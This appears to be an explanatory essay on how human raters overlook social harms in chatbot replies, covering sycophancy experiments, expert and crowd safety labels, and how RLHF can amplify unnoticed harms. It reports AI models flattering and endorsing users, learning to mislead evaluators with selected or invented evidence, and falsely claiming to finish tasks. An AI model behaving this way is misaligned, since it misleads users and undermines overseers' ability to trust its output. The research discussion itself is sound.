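Developers may not be able to rely on users' ratings to discourage replies that agree too readily, because many users seem to prefer such replies. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people seek advice on a personal problem from three versions of a chatbot. The sycophantic version supported their views, a neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned their reasoning. The versions were unlabelled, and participants had a short conversation with each. Afterwards, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

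People who chose the more agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore wanted sympathetic company, which is reasonable after a quarrel, and had not mistaken agreement for good advice. A developer who trains on their choices will still get a more agreeable chatbot.

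There are also signs that users do not recognise flattery when they get it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The people who got approval rated the replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. In the first version of the paper, released under the same title in 2025, the researchers also report that participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" and "fair". People who had talked to the disapproving one mentioned objectivity about as often.

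More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale for respect, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.66, and the one instructed to agree at almost any cost scored 4.47. But the ordinary model, which had no such instructions, did about as well as the flattering versions. It was already quite flattering, siding with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three sets of test questions where 50 per cent would be neutral. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its opinions, so participants may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

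All of these people were taking part in experiments, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers ratings that users gave to real conversations. It uses the term "disempowerment potential" for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there was evidence that the distortion had happened, the thumbs-up rate was well below average for value judgements and actions but still above average for beliefs. Users seem to notice some of the harm once it has happened, but someone who has come to believe something false has no particular reason to complain. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they do not show which replies users liked.

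### The user and the other person in the quarrel

A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user about her sister could harm either of them. The user might become harder to please or lose a relationship she values, and the sister might be unfairly accused or never get the apology she is waiting for. A therapist rating the reply may think mainly of the user, and a user who is satisfied with the reply has even less reason to think of her sister.

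Ibrahim and colleagues looked for effects on users in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions, and the rest used no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their mood was no worse. The effect might be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers had picked topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But the trial was short, and many people use chatbots for years.

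The evidence of harm to the other person in a conflict comes mostly from what users say they intend to do. Cheng and colleagues had participants talk to a chatbot about their real conflicts. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a single reply. The effects were in the same direction but larger. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to write a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproval.

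One of these experiments varied the tone of the reply. A warm, informal reply had no more influence on people's sense of being right than a machine-like one, but whose side the reply took had a large effect. The approving replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see the quarrel. The result on tone supports Chi and colleagues' decision to score soothing separately from endorsing, since a rater who judges by tone will be looking at the wrong thing.

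The size of these effects depends on the comparison, though. Cheng and colleagues' other chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the two groups combines the effects of approval and harsh disapproval. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, and some of the people whom the disapproving chatbot persuaded to apologise may not have owed an apology. The imagined quarrels came from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong, so a missing apology there more plausibly harms someone.

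Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in another experiment, with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. One explanation is that disapproval produced much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. Another is that users interpret neutral replies as agreement, so the two chatbots may not have seemed very different. Cheng and colleagues noticed this when they tried out neutral replies. The experiments also measured different things, since a person can blame her sister no more than before and still see no need to apologise.

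A chatbot can also side with both people in a conflict. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite points of view. The ordinary model told both people they were not at fault in 24.6 per cent of the pairs, and the most flattering version did so in 62.7 per cent. Sometimes neither person is at fault, but both versions judged the same conflicts, so most of the increase must come from flattery. Even a well-trained rater cannot detect this by reading one conversation at a time, because each reply looks reasonable by itself.

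It is also not obvious that judging such quarrels takes a professional. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on posts where Reddit readers had found the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The readers needed no clinical qualification to disagree. They were asked directly who was in the wrong and had no commercial reason to please the poster.

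### Trust-and-safety experts and a diverse crowd

Technology companies employ trust-and-safety specialists to write rules for raters and oversee tests of AI systems. Researchers often treat these specialists' verdicts as "gold" labels, the correct answers against which they mark other raters. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study led from Google, compared such labels with the ratings of a varied group of 104 American raters on 350 provocative chatbot conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed these conversations, with the same raters. The table gives the percentage of conversations in each category.

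| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 20 | 4 |
| Crowd majority: safe | 30 | 46 |

The crowd and the experts disagreed on 119 of the conversations (34 per cent). Measured against the experts' judgments, the crowd's sensitivity was only 40 per cent and its specificity was 92 per cent. Agreement between individual crowd members and the experts was 0.20 on a kappa-like scale.

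Wang and colleagues argue that a diverse crowd's life experience lets it recognise harms in context that a few experts may not fully capture. The argument is reasonable, but their own counts offer little support for it. The crowd majority flagged about 14 conversations that the experts had passed, while the experts flagged about 105 that the crowd had passed. The researchers also do not establish that the 14 contained harms of this kind.

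The experts were also more concerned about prejudice. They cited bias over inherited characteristics, such as race, in 24.6 per cent of cases, against 11.6 per cent for the crowd. For bias over gender or sexuality, the figures were 11.5 and 2.8 per cent. The crowd more often objected to harmful advice and to the chatbot tolerating abuse of itself. On sexist conversations, agreement between crowd and experts fell to 0.08, but members of the crowd were fairly consistent with one another, so the difference looks systematic rather than random. The experts complained more about sexism, although Wang and colleagues see it as a subject on which the crowd has valuable experience.

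Some of the gap comes from taking a majority vote. Crowd raters chose "unsafe" in 33 per cent of their individual ratings, but a majority chose it for only 24 per cent of the conversations, so a minority may sometimes have noticed a real harm and been outvoted. In one conversation the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. The experts called this unsafe, as did 71 per cent of Black raters, 70 per cent of Latino raters and 59 per cent of Asian raters, but only 44 per cent of White raters did, so a majority vote among White raters alone would not have flagged it.

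In other cases it is doubtful that the crowd missed anything. One user wished the chatbot a happy Fourth of July and talked about setting off fireworks, and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked the conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the law varies by US state. That is a sensible concern for a company's lawyers, but a rater who considered the chat harmless had not obviously overlooked a harm to anybody. The crowd agreed with the experts least on breaches of company policy, at 0.13 compared with 0.31 on harmful content, but raters could not be expected to know the policies as well as the people who write them.

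The gold labels are also less authoritative than their name suggests. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* that one specialist labelled the conversations and five others then verified the labels. People checking a colleague's label may be less likely to disagree with it than people labelling from scratch, so the six specialists did not give six independent opinions. The experts' own backgrounds are unknown, and no second panel of experts judged the same conversations. Part of the 34 per cent disagreement may therefore be what any two panels would produce, as with the figures for ingroup and outgroup raters.

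An older study by Patton and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, is a better example of experts missing something. It compared two groups who labelled images from Twitter: social work graduate students with specific training on gangs, and community members. The community members identified gang-related objects that the students had missed. Unlike the fireworks, these were things the students were trying to find, and they failed because they did not know what the community members knew.

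## Why do raters miss these harms, and would more raters help?

The students who overlooked gang-related objects did not know what the objects meant, which someone could have explained to them. Raters also miss harms for reasons that more information would not fix. They may not think to look, they may see the effect but not count it as harm, or they may enjoy a reply too much to question it. Hiring more raters helps when their mistakes differ. If most of them overlook the same harm, a larger panel is even more likely to miss it, and a model that learns from their ratings may produce more of it.

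### Four causes

Three raters might fail to flag the compliment about a blind person's fashion sense for different reasons. The first does not know what "even though" implies, and would learn it from an explanation. The second would see the implication if asked, but misses it because she is checking for insults and threats. A question about stereotypes might be enough to draw her attention to it. The third notices the condescension but applies a different standard from the disabled raters who objected, and considers it too slight to call harmful.

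Self-interest matters more with chatbots. The user who complained about her sister likes hearing that she was right, so she has little reason to object to the reply. The obvious remedy is to have someone else rate the reply.

These raters all look the same in the data because each of them marks the item as acceptable. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what they know or what she asks them, and see whether their judgments change. Even then, the causes can be hard to separate in borderline cases. A rater who believes a stereotype may read a demeaning post as a plain statement of fact, and it is hard to tell whether he is wrong about the facts or is applying the wrong standard.

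### Showing raters the conversation

Raters can misread a reply when they don't see the comment it answers. "Great argument!" reads as praise, but on one of Wikipedia's discussion pages it answered a comment that called somebody "inherently stupid". In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from these pages to two groups of paid raters. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the title of the discussion and the previous comment. Raters called 11 comments toxic without context (4.4 per cent) and 16 with it (6.4 per cent). Nine comments were rated toxic only with context, and four only without it.

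A nine-to-four split is weak evidence of a direction, because 13 coin tosses would give one at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. But a larger sample showed the same increase. Raters called 0.6 per cent of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and 1.5 per cent of another 10,000 with context.

Some of the increase may have come from a question that made raters more alert. In early trials with longer threads, raters had tended to ignore the context, so the researchers required them to say whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the one they were judging.

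On Twitter, context had the opposite effect. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), raters judged 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding thread. They called 18 per cent abusive when they saw the tweets alone and 10 per cent with the thread. Much of the difference involved swearing. The correlation between containing profanity and being judged abusive was 0.77 for tweets alone and 0.39 for tweets in their threads, where it was often clear that a curse was a joke between friends.

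Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, compared the share of raters who objected to each of 10,000 online comments with and without the previous comment in view. When raters could see the previous comment, the share again fell more often than it rose (24.3 per cent of comments against 9.6 per cent). They describe this as consistent with the 2020 experiment, although that experiment found an increase.

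Part of the fall comes from the difference in the number of raters. Ten people judged each comment alone, and five others judged it in context. If every rater had a 5 per cent chance of objecting regardless of context, ten raters would produce at least one objection 40 per cent of the time, and five only 23 per cent. The share of raters objecting would then fall for about 31 per cent of comments and rise for 21 per cent. The actual imbalance between falls and rises was larger, so context may well have softened some verdicts, but differences between the two groups of raters could also have contributed.

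The conflicting results make sense if raters use the conversation to work out what a comment means. A thread can show that a polite comment is a sneer or that a rude one is a joke, and which happens more often depends on how people write on the site. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which reviews these experiments and some later ones, also concludes that context matters but not always in the same direction. Context also doesn't always bring outgroup raters' judgments closer to those of the people affected. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, invented threads led outgroup raters to miss more harm.

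Context changed the yes-or-no label for only about 5 per cent of comments in both the 2020 experiment and the one by Xenos and colleagues. But both experiments drew comments at random, and most comments on such sites are harmless however one reads them.

### Hints, definitions and rules

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave raters much less context than a thread. Their raters judged tweets, many of them in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. Some raters saw only the tweet, while others also saw a note of its likely dialect or instructions to think about the writer's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in the dialect.

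| Question | Tweet alone | Dialect hint | Race hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

The hints did not explain what any word meant, so raters who changed their verdicts were probably using something they already knew, which suggests they had not been paying attention to it. But three-quarters of the raters were White, and as Sap and colleagues note, they may have been influenced by a wish not to seem prejudiced. The study also did not ask speakers of the dialect which objections were mistaken. A hint that makes raters more lenient could remove false alarms but also let real abuse through.

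The two questions also help to separate what raters know about offence from what they find offensive themselves. Raters without a hint thought that 42.5 per cent of the tweets could offend someone, but only 26.9 per cent offended them personally, so they often recognised an offence that they did not share. A developer who asks only whether a post offends the rater would wrongly conclude that some of these raters had failed to recognise the offence.

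A short definition seems to do little to help people recognize hate speech. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees, and gave 25 of the people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Those with the definition did not call significantly more or fewer tweets hate speech, but they wanted to ban 33 per cent of the tweets, while the others wanted to ban 18 per cent. The definition was Twitter's rule about what it bans, so people who read it also learned that Twitter bans hate speech. Agreement was poor in both groups, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29.

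Detailed rules have a much larger effect. In an experiment from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups labelled the same 200 tweets. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal view, 0.15 in the group with a short definition and 0.78 in the group with full guidelines. This shows that raters can apply a standard that is not their own. It is unclear which part of the guidelines mattered, because they explain terms, direct attention and settle borderline cases all at once. Whether raters then catch the harms that affected people see depends on who wrote the guidelines.

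Discussion can produce agreement too. The raters in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) were unanimous on only 66 per cent of speech samples at first, but after long discussion they agreed on all but one. Raters may have pointed out things that others had missed, or the more stubborn may have prevailed.

Raters bring their own beliefs to the task. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with raters' views on racism, free speech and politics. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black remarks toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. These raters seem to apply one standard to remarks about Black people and another to remarks in a Black dialect, since greater tolerance in general would have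 lowered both kinds of rating. Extra information may not change how they judge.

None of these experiments tests the effect of self-interest, because the raters were judging other people's remarks. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers than if strangers rate them. A developer could test this by training one model each way and comparing them, but Shapira and colleagues did not. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Chi and colleagues' generalists were rating replies to strangers and still missed 40 per cent of the endorsement, even with a checklist that asked about it.

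### When the majority is wrong

Suppose that each rater catches a certain harm with probability p, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three catches it when at least two of them do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each rater independently has a 60 per cent chance of catching a harm, a majority of three raters catches it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 catches it 98 per cent of the time. If each rater's chance is 40 per cent, those figures fall to 35 per cent and about 2 per cent. Adding raters makes the second result worse because each rater is more likely to miss the harm than catch it.

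An average catch rate can hide this. If raters catch easier harms 80 per cent of the time and harder ones 40 per cent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common, a single rater catches 60 per cent overall and a majority vote of three catches 62 per cent. A majority vote of 101 catches only 51 per cent, because it finds nearly all the easier harms and almost none of the harder ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

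It is unclear whether raters miss endorsement at random or because most people overlook it. The generalists in Chi and colleagues' study hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08 compared with 0.29 for soothing. Much of their error was therefore probably random, and more raters might have helped. A majority vote of three raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements. If all 30 were equally hard to spot, each rater would have caught about 57 per cent, and a majority vote of 101 such raters would catch about 91 per cent. But if the 12 missed endorsements were ones that most people overlook, a bigger panel would miss them too. Having a second, larger panel rate the same replies would show which explanation is right.

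Real raters are also not independent. People with similar schooling, politics or experience of a group tend to find the same remarks innocent, so the tenth such rater adds less than the second. According to *Odds Law*, the votes of n raters vary about as much as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent raters, where γ is the correlation between raters' errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

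*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, tested nine language models as judges on questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the questions.

Recruiting by a single demographic trait may not make a human panel's ratings much more varied. In one collection of hate speech ratings, *Who and What?* (2026) found no reliable effect of any single trait, but a strong effect of ideology and age in combination. Working conditions could also make different raters judge more alike. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not measured, that long periods of distressing work change what raters reward.

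A developer could let any one of three raters flag a reply instead of following the majority. If each rater catches 40 per cent of harms, the panel catches 78 per cent. False alarms would also rise, because three raters who each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless replies would together flag 14 per cent of them. This rule would add to the false alarms where generalists already object too much, as with posts about women or gay people.

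### What training does with harms that raters overlook

In an idealised version of training on human ratings, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × exp(βr)

where r is the reply's reward score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a model starts with 70 per cent harmless replies and 10 per cent each of open insults, subtle condescension and flattering endorsement. Raters notice the insults and prefer a harmless reply 80 per cent of the time. They miss the condescension, so they choose between a condescending reply and a harmless one at random. They also miss the harm in flattering endorsement, but they enjoy the flattery and prefer it to a harmless reply 60 per cent of the time. If harmless replies score 0, the usual formula for rater preferences gives insults −1.39, condescension 0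 and flattering endorsement 0.41. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply as training optimises more strongly for these scores.

| Kind of reply | Before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70 | 72 | 61 | 45 |
| Open insult | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle condescension | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Flattering endorsement | 10 | 15 | 30 | 49 |

Gentle training makes the model slightly safer because it removes most of the insults. Stronger training raises the share of harmful replies from 30 to 55 per cent, yet the same raters would find almost nothing wrong. More ratings would not help, because the example already assumes the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

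*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. It concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. Reviewers share biases, so a second reviewer may miss the same errors. Judging social harm is this kind of task wherever raters tend to miss the same harms.

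Bowkis and colleagues argue that this effect exists but do not measure it. They cite evidence that current models make errors, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks 29 per cent of the time. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did measure something close to it for factual errors. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such answers. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41 per cent of its answers before and 65 per cent after. With a reward model based on general user preferences, the acceptance rate rose from 47 to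 70 per cent. The model had hardly become more accurate, but it had learned to select or invent evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the wrong answers.

Training can make a model more or less likely to agree with users' mistakes, depending on which replies the reward model favours. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On 30 to 40 per cent of these questions, the reward models scored agreement above correction on average. When the researchers sampled many replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These experiments concerned factual mistakes, so they do not show how strongly training increases condescension or one-sided sympathy.

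Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. This requires a detector that can tell mild endorsement from neutrality, which they consider difficult. A developer extending this idea to social harm would also need to have the detector checked by people who can recognise the harm.

### A different standard

Some disagreement about standards is only about where to draw the line. Two raters may agree that one remark is more demeaning than another, while one of them flags both and the other flags neither. It then helps to ask raters which of two remarks is worse. In simulations, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found that such comparisons gave more accurate labels than majority votes when raters had different thresholds. Someone must still decide where in the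 ranking remarks become harmful, and comparisons help less when raters disagree about the ranking itself.

An AI assistant can give a rater knowledge she lacks or direct her attention. If she still doesn't consider a condescending remark harmful, the developer has to decide whose standard of harm applies before anyone can score her answer.

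## Whose judgement should count as the right answer?

A researcher can take the reference judgement for social harm from at least six sources: the majority of affected raters, the consensus of professionals, a written policy that trained staff apply, measurements of what happens to people, the verdict of a panel that has discussed the case, or the full spread of opinion with no single right answer. None suits every harm. The choice also affects how well a rater or an oversight method appears to perform, sometimes by a factor of three.

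### The majority of affected raters

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for asking the people a remark targets whether it is harmful. Those people would suffer most of the harm, and they probably have the most relevant experience. The first reason gives them a claim to be heard even if they judge harm no better than anyone else. The second is a claim about what they know, so evidence can count against it.

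That claim comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* says that writers such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it from the Marxist idea that workers, from their standpoint, can see things about capitalism that owners do not. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) calls the theory's central insight an "inversion thesis", meaning that people whom society marginalises may know some things better than people with more power, because of what they typically experience and how they make sense of it.

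Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply standpoint theory to rating and break it into three claims. First, what a person is in a position to know depends on her history and social situation. Second, a standpoint is a set of concepts and habits of attention that people achieve together by reflecting on oppression and resisting it. Third, people who have achieved a standpoint often know more about certain subjects. Their example is the phrase "strong Black woman", which a generalist rater would read as a compliment. A woman who has heard it many times, and has discussed with others what people expect of her afterwards, may recognise it as a stereotype.

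According to Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, critics mainly object that standpoint theory has to treat the members of an oppressed group as essentially alike, and that it claims too much about what oppressed people know. Its defenders reply that they never said oppression automatically brings knowledge. Wylie, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that social position affects knowledge only in some cases and on particular problems. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that outsiders can achieve a standpoint too, so men can achieve a feminist one.

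This defence makes hiring raters harder, because a recruitment website can find people who tick a box for "Black" or "disabled", but the box does not show which of them have achieved a standpoint. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect ratings, likewise calls age, gender and race poor substitutes for lived experience. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest recruiting through community organisations and advocacy groups. This would probably find people who have thought hard about the harm, but would also favour those who share the organisation's politics.

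Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, take a stronger view. They argue that raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience, and that no guidelines can make up for the lack of it. The social work students missed gang-related objects in Twitter images even though, according to *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), community members had helped to train them, which is some evidence for this view. Cercas Curry and colleagues also cite a finding that White raters were much less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. But a difference between two groups' ratings shows incompetence only if something other than one group's ratings settles who is right. Someone could check whether an object in a photograph is gang-related, but it is harder to settle whether a remark is condescending without relying on somebody's ratings.

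The case for using raters from the affected group is strongest when the harm lies in what a remark implies about that group, as with the compliment to autistic people. It is weaker when the harm comes later or when members of the group disagree.

### Disagreement among affected people

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three language models with 175 prompts about disability. Some prompts were hostile, and others were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. The researchers drew up twelve categories of harm together with disabled people, who could veto any they did not recognise. Four raters with experience of disability then judged the 525 replies, two to each reply.

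The raters' average kappa was only 0.31, and they disagreed on 143 of the replies (27 per cent). Agreement was lowest on pity (0.09) and on erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. It was highest on physical danger and stereotyping. The raters included the authors, who had helped to define the categories and so might be expected to agree more than strangers would.

A fifth person settled the disputes, calling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe. Including these replies raised the harm rate from 17.5 per cent of the 382 undisputed replies to 23.6 per cent of all 525. Each disputed reply had already been flagged by one of the two original raters, so the rise does not mean that the fifth rater discovered harms the others had missed.

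The fifth rater, an expert in red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), had no lived experience of disability but decided the cases on which disabled people disagreed. Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category.

There were other ways to settle the disputes. The two original raters both flagged the same 67 or so replies. Suppose a generalist flags those and no others. The table shows how her sensitivity depends on the rule that produces the reference judgement.

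| A reply counts as harmful if | Harmful replies | Harm rate | Generalist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| both raters flag it | 67 | 13% | 100% |
| both flag it, or the fifth rater does | 124 | 24% | 54% |
| either rater flags it | 210 | 40% | 32% |

Her work is the same in every row. A researcher could choose the last rule to show that generalists need help, or the first to show that they manage well.

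Some of the disagreement may be about how harmful something must be to count as harmful. All four raters also scored the prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories in almost the same order. Each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability. A panel with a different mix of disabilities would probably have produced different labels.

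People targeted by reclaimed slurs disagree about them at least as much. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 people through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and six or nine members of the targeted group judged each post. The raters recorded whether the use was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. They also decided whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

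Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a fellow member of the group. On whether to report a post by an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the slurs against gay people and women, but −0.06 for the slur against Black people. The negative figure may be misleading, because alpha can fall to zero when nearly every rater wants to report nearly every post, even though they rarely disagree.

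In interviews with seven of the raters, Chance and colleagues found that personal history accounted for some of the differences. One trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur because they felt that it belonged to gay men who are not trans. Other disagreements had simpler causes, such as the raters' lack of training and posts that used a slur word innocently, to mean cigarettes or an actual dog. A few people from AI research networks cannot represent Black, queer or female opinion in general, but their disagreements show that members of the same group need not agree.

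The supposed author's identity also changed how accurate an automated system appeared to be. Chance and colleagues compared the Perspective classifier's scores with the share of raters who would report each post containing the slur against Black people. The average gap was 0.14 when the supposed author was an outsider and 0.42 when the supposed author was Black. The same scores therefore look fairly accurate or very poor depending on the author's identity, which the post may not reveal.

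Chance and colleagues conclude that labels from members of the group are not a sufficient gold standard. It can still be reasonable to prefer group members to outsiders, because disagreement among people who know a word's history does not make people who don't know it better judges. A researcher could use the majority label for posts where the majority is large and mark the rest as disputed.

### Professional consensus

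A person who reads a reply knows how it made her feel, but may not know how such replies will affect her over several months. A clinician who has treated many people with the same problem may have a better idea. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep asking a chatbot whether she has locked the door. Each reassuring answer calms her, but a therapist would worry that it strengthens the compulsion. Kim and colleagues found replies that encouraged compulsive habits in this way.

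A whole profession can be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A panel of psychiatrists in 1960 might have agreed closely about how a counsellor should answer a gay teenager, and their answers could have done him great harm. Their high agreement would have made their judgement look more reliable as a reference.

Professionals often disagree with each other. The two counsellors in Chi and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about endorsement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) mentions a test in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they checked.

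One reason to rely on professionals is that researchers can test their predictions and correct them. Researchers can also ask a therapist what a reply is likely to lead to, rather than whether it is harmful, and let others decide whether that outcome is acceptable. Used this way, professional consensus suits harms that build up gradually and that clinicians have seen before, such as compulsions, eating disorders and perhaps hardened grievances. It is less suited to deciding whether disabled people should feel insulted by a joke.

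### A written policy

People can read a policy in advance and challenge its wording, and trained staff can apply it consistently. In the experiment with 200 tweets, raters with full guidelines agreed with each other far more than raters who gave their personal views. A platform that handles millions of posts has good reason to want a clear policy, and so does a user who wants to know why her post was removed.

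But staff can apply a bad policy consistently too. The specialists who marked a cheerful chat about fireworks as unsafe may have followed their company's rules correctly. A policy can also leave out harms its writers did not think of, and raters who follow it will then overlook them.

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) looked for such omissions by asking 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, about 50 each. Participants noted whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and could add comments. Many of the 5,372 comments described reactions that the form had no category for. Fear was the emotion participants mentioned most often, and many of those mentions were about images they had not classed as harmful. Some found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others objected to the prompt rather than the image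 it produced.

Participants commented on only 17 per cent of the images they rated, and a third of participants never commented, so the comments do not show how common these reactions were. The researchers also used a language model to look for moral reasoning, and it found some in 24 per cent of the comments. This figure is rough, because when they tested the model on posts that people had labelled, it detected between 19 and 42 per cent of the moral content, depending on the type, and raised many false alarms.

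The same study shows why a policy has to specify whose reaction a rater should report. Participants scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it, and again for how harmful they thought other people would find it. Black participants averaged 1.09 for themselves and 1.23 for others, and White participants averaged 0.70 and 1.04. A developer who asked only about other people would therefore see a gap of 0.19 between the two groups, instead of the 0.39 gap in their own reactions.

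White participants also had a larger gap between their two scores than other participants did. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed the images about race and nationality, so it did not depend on people reacting to pictures of their own group. Such differences between groups of raters are not always evidence that affected people know more about the harms they face.

Policy writers can revise a policy when raters report a harm it leaves out. They can also accept more than one answer for an ambiguous post. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 300 posts from three collections and gave each post up to three labels: one based on the words alone, one that allowed for a harmless reading, and one that assumed the speaker belonged to the group mentioned. The majority verdict on a post could differ between labels. A policy on reclaimed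 slurs could use labels like these, although Arhin and colleagues caution that they do not guarantee better agreement.

Policies work best for harms that people can describe in advance, such as threats or publishing someone's home address. If a policy uses a word like "condescending", raters will disagree about what the word means instead.

### Measured consequences

If harm is something that happens to people, the most direct way to identify it is to study what happens to them. Outcome studies can also give us a reason to reject a judgement that everyone else shares. For example, if therapists and users both liked a kind of reply, but a good trial found that people who received it became lonelier, the therapists and users would have a reason to change their minds.

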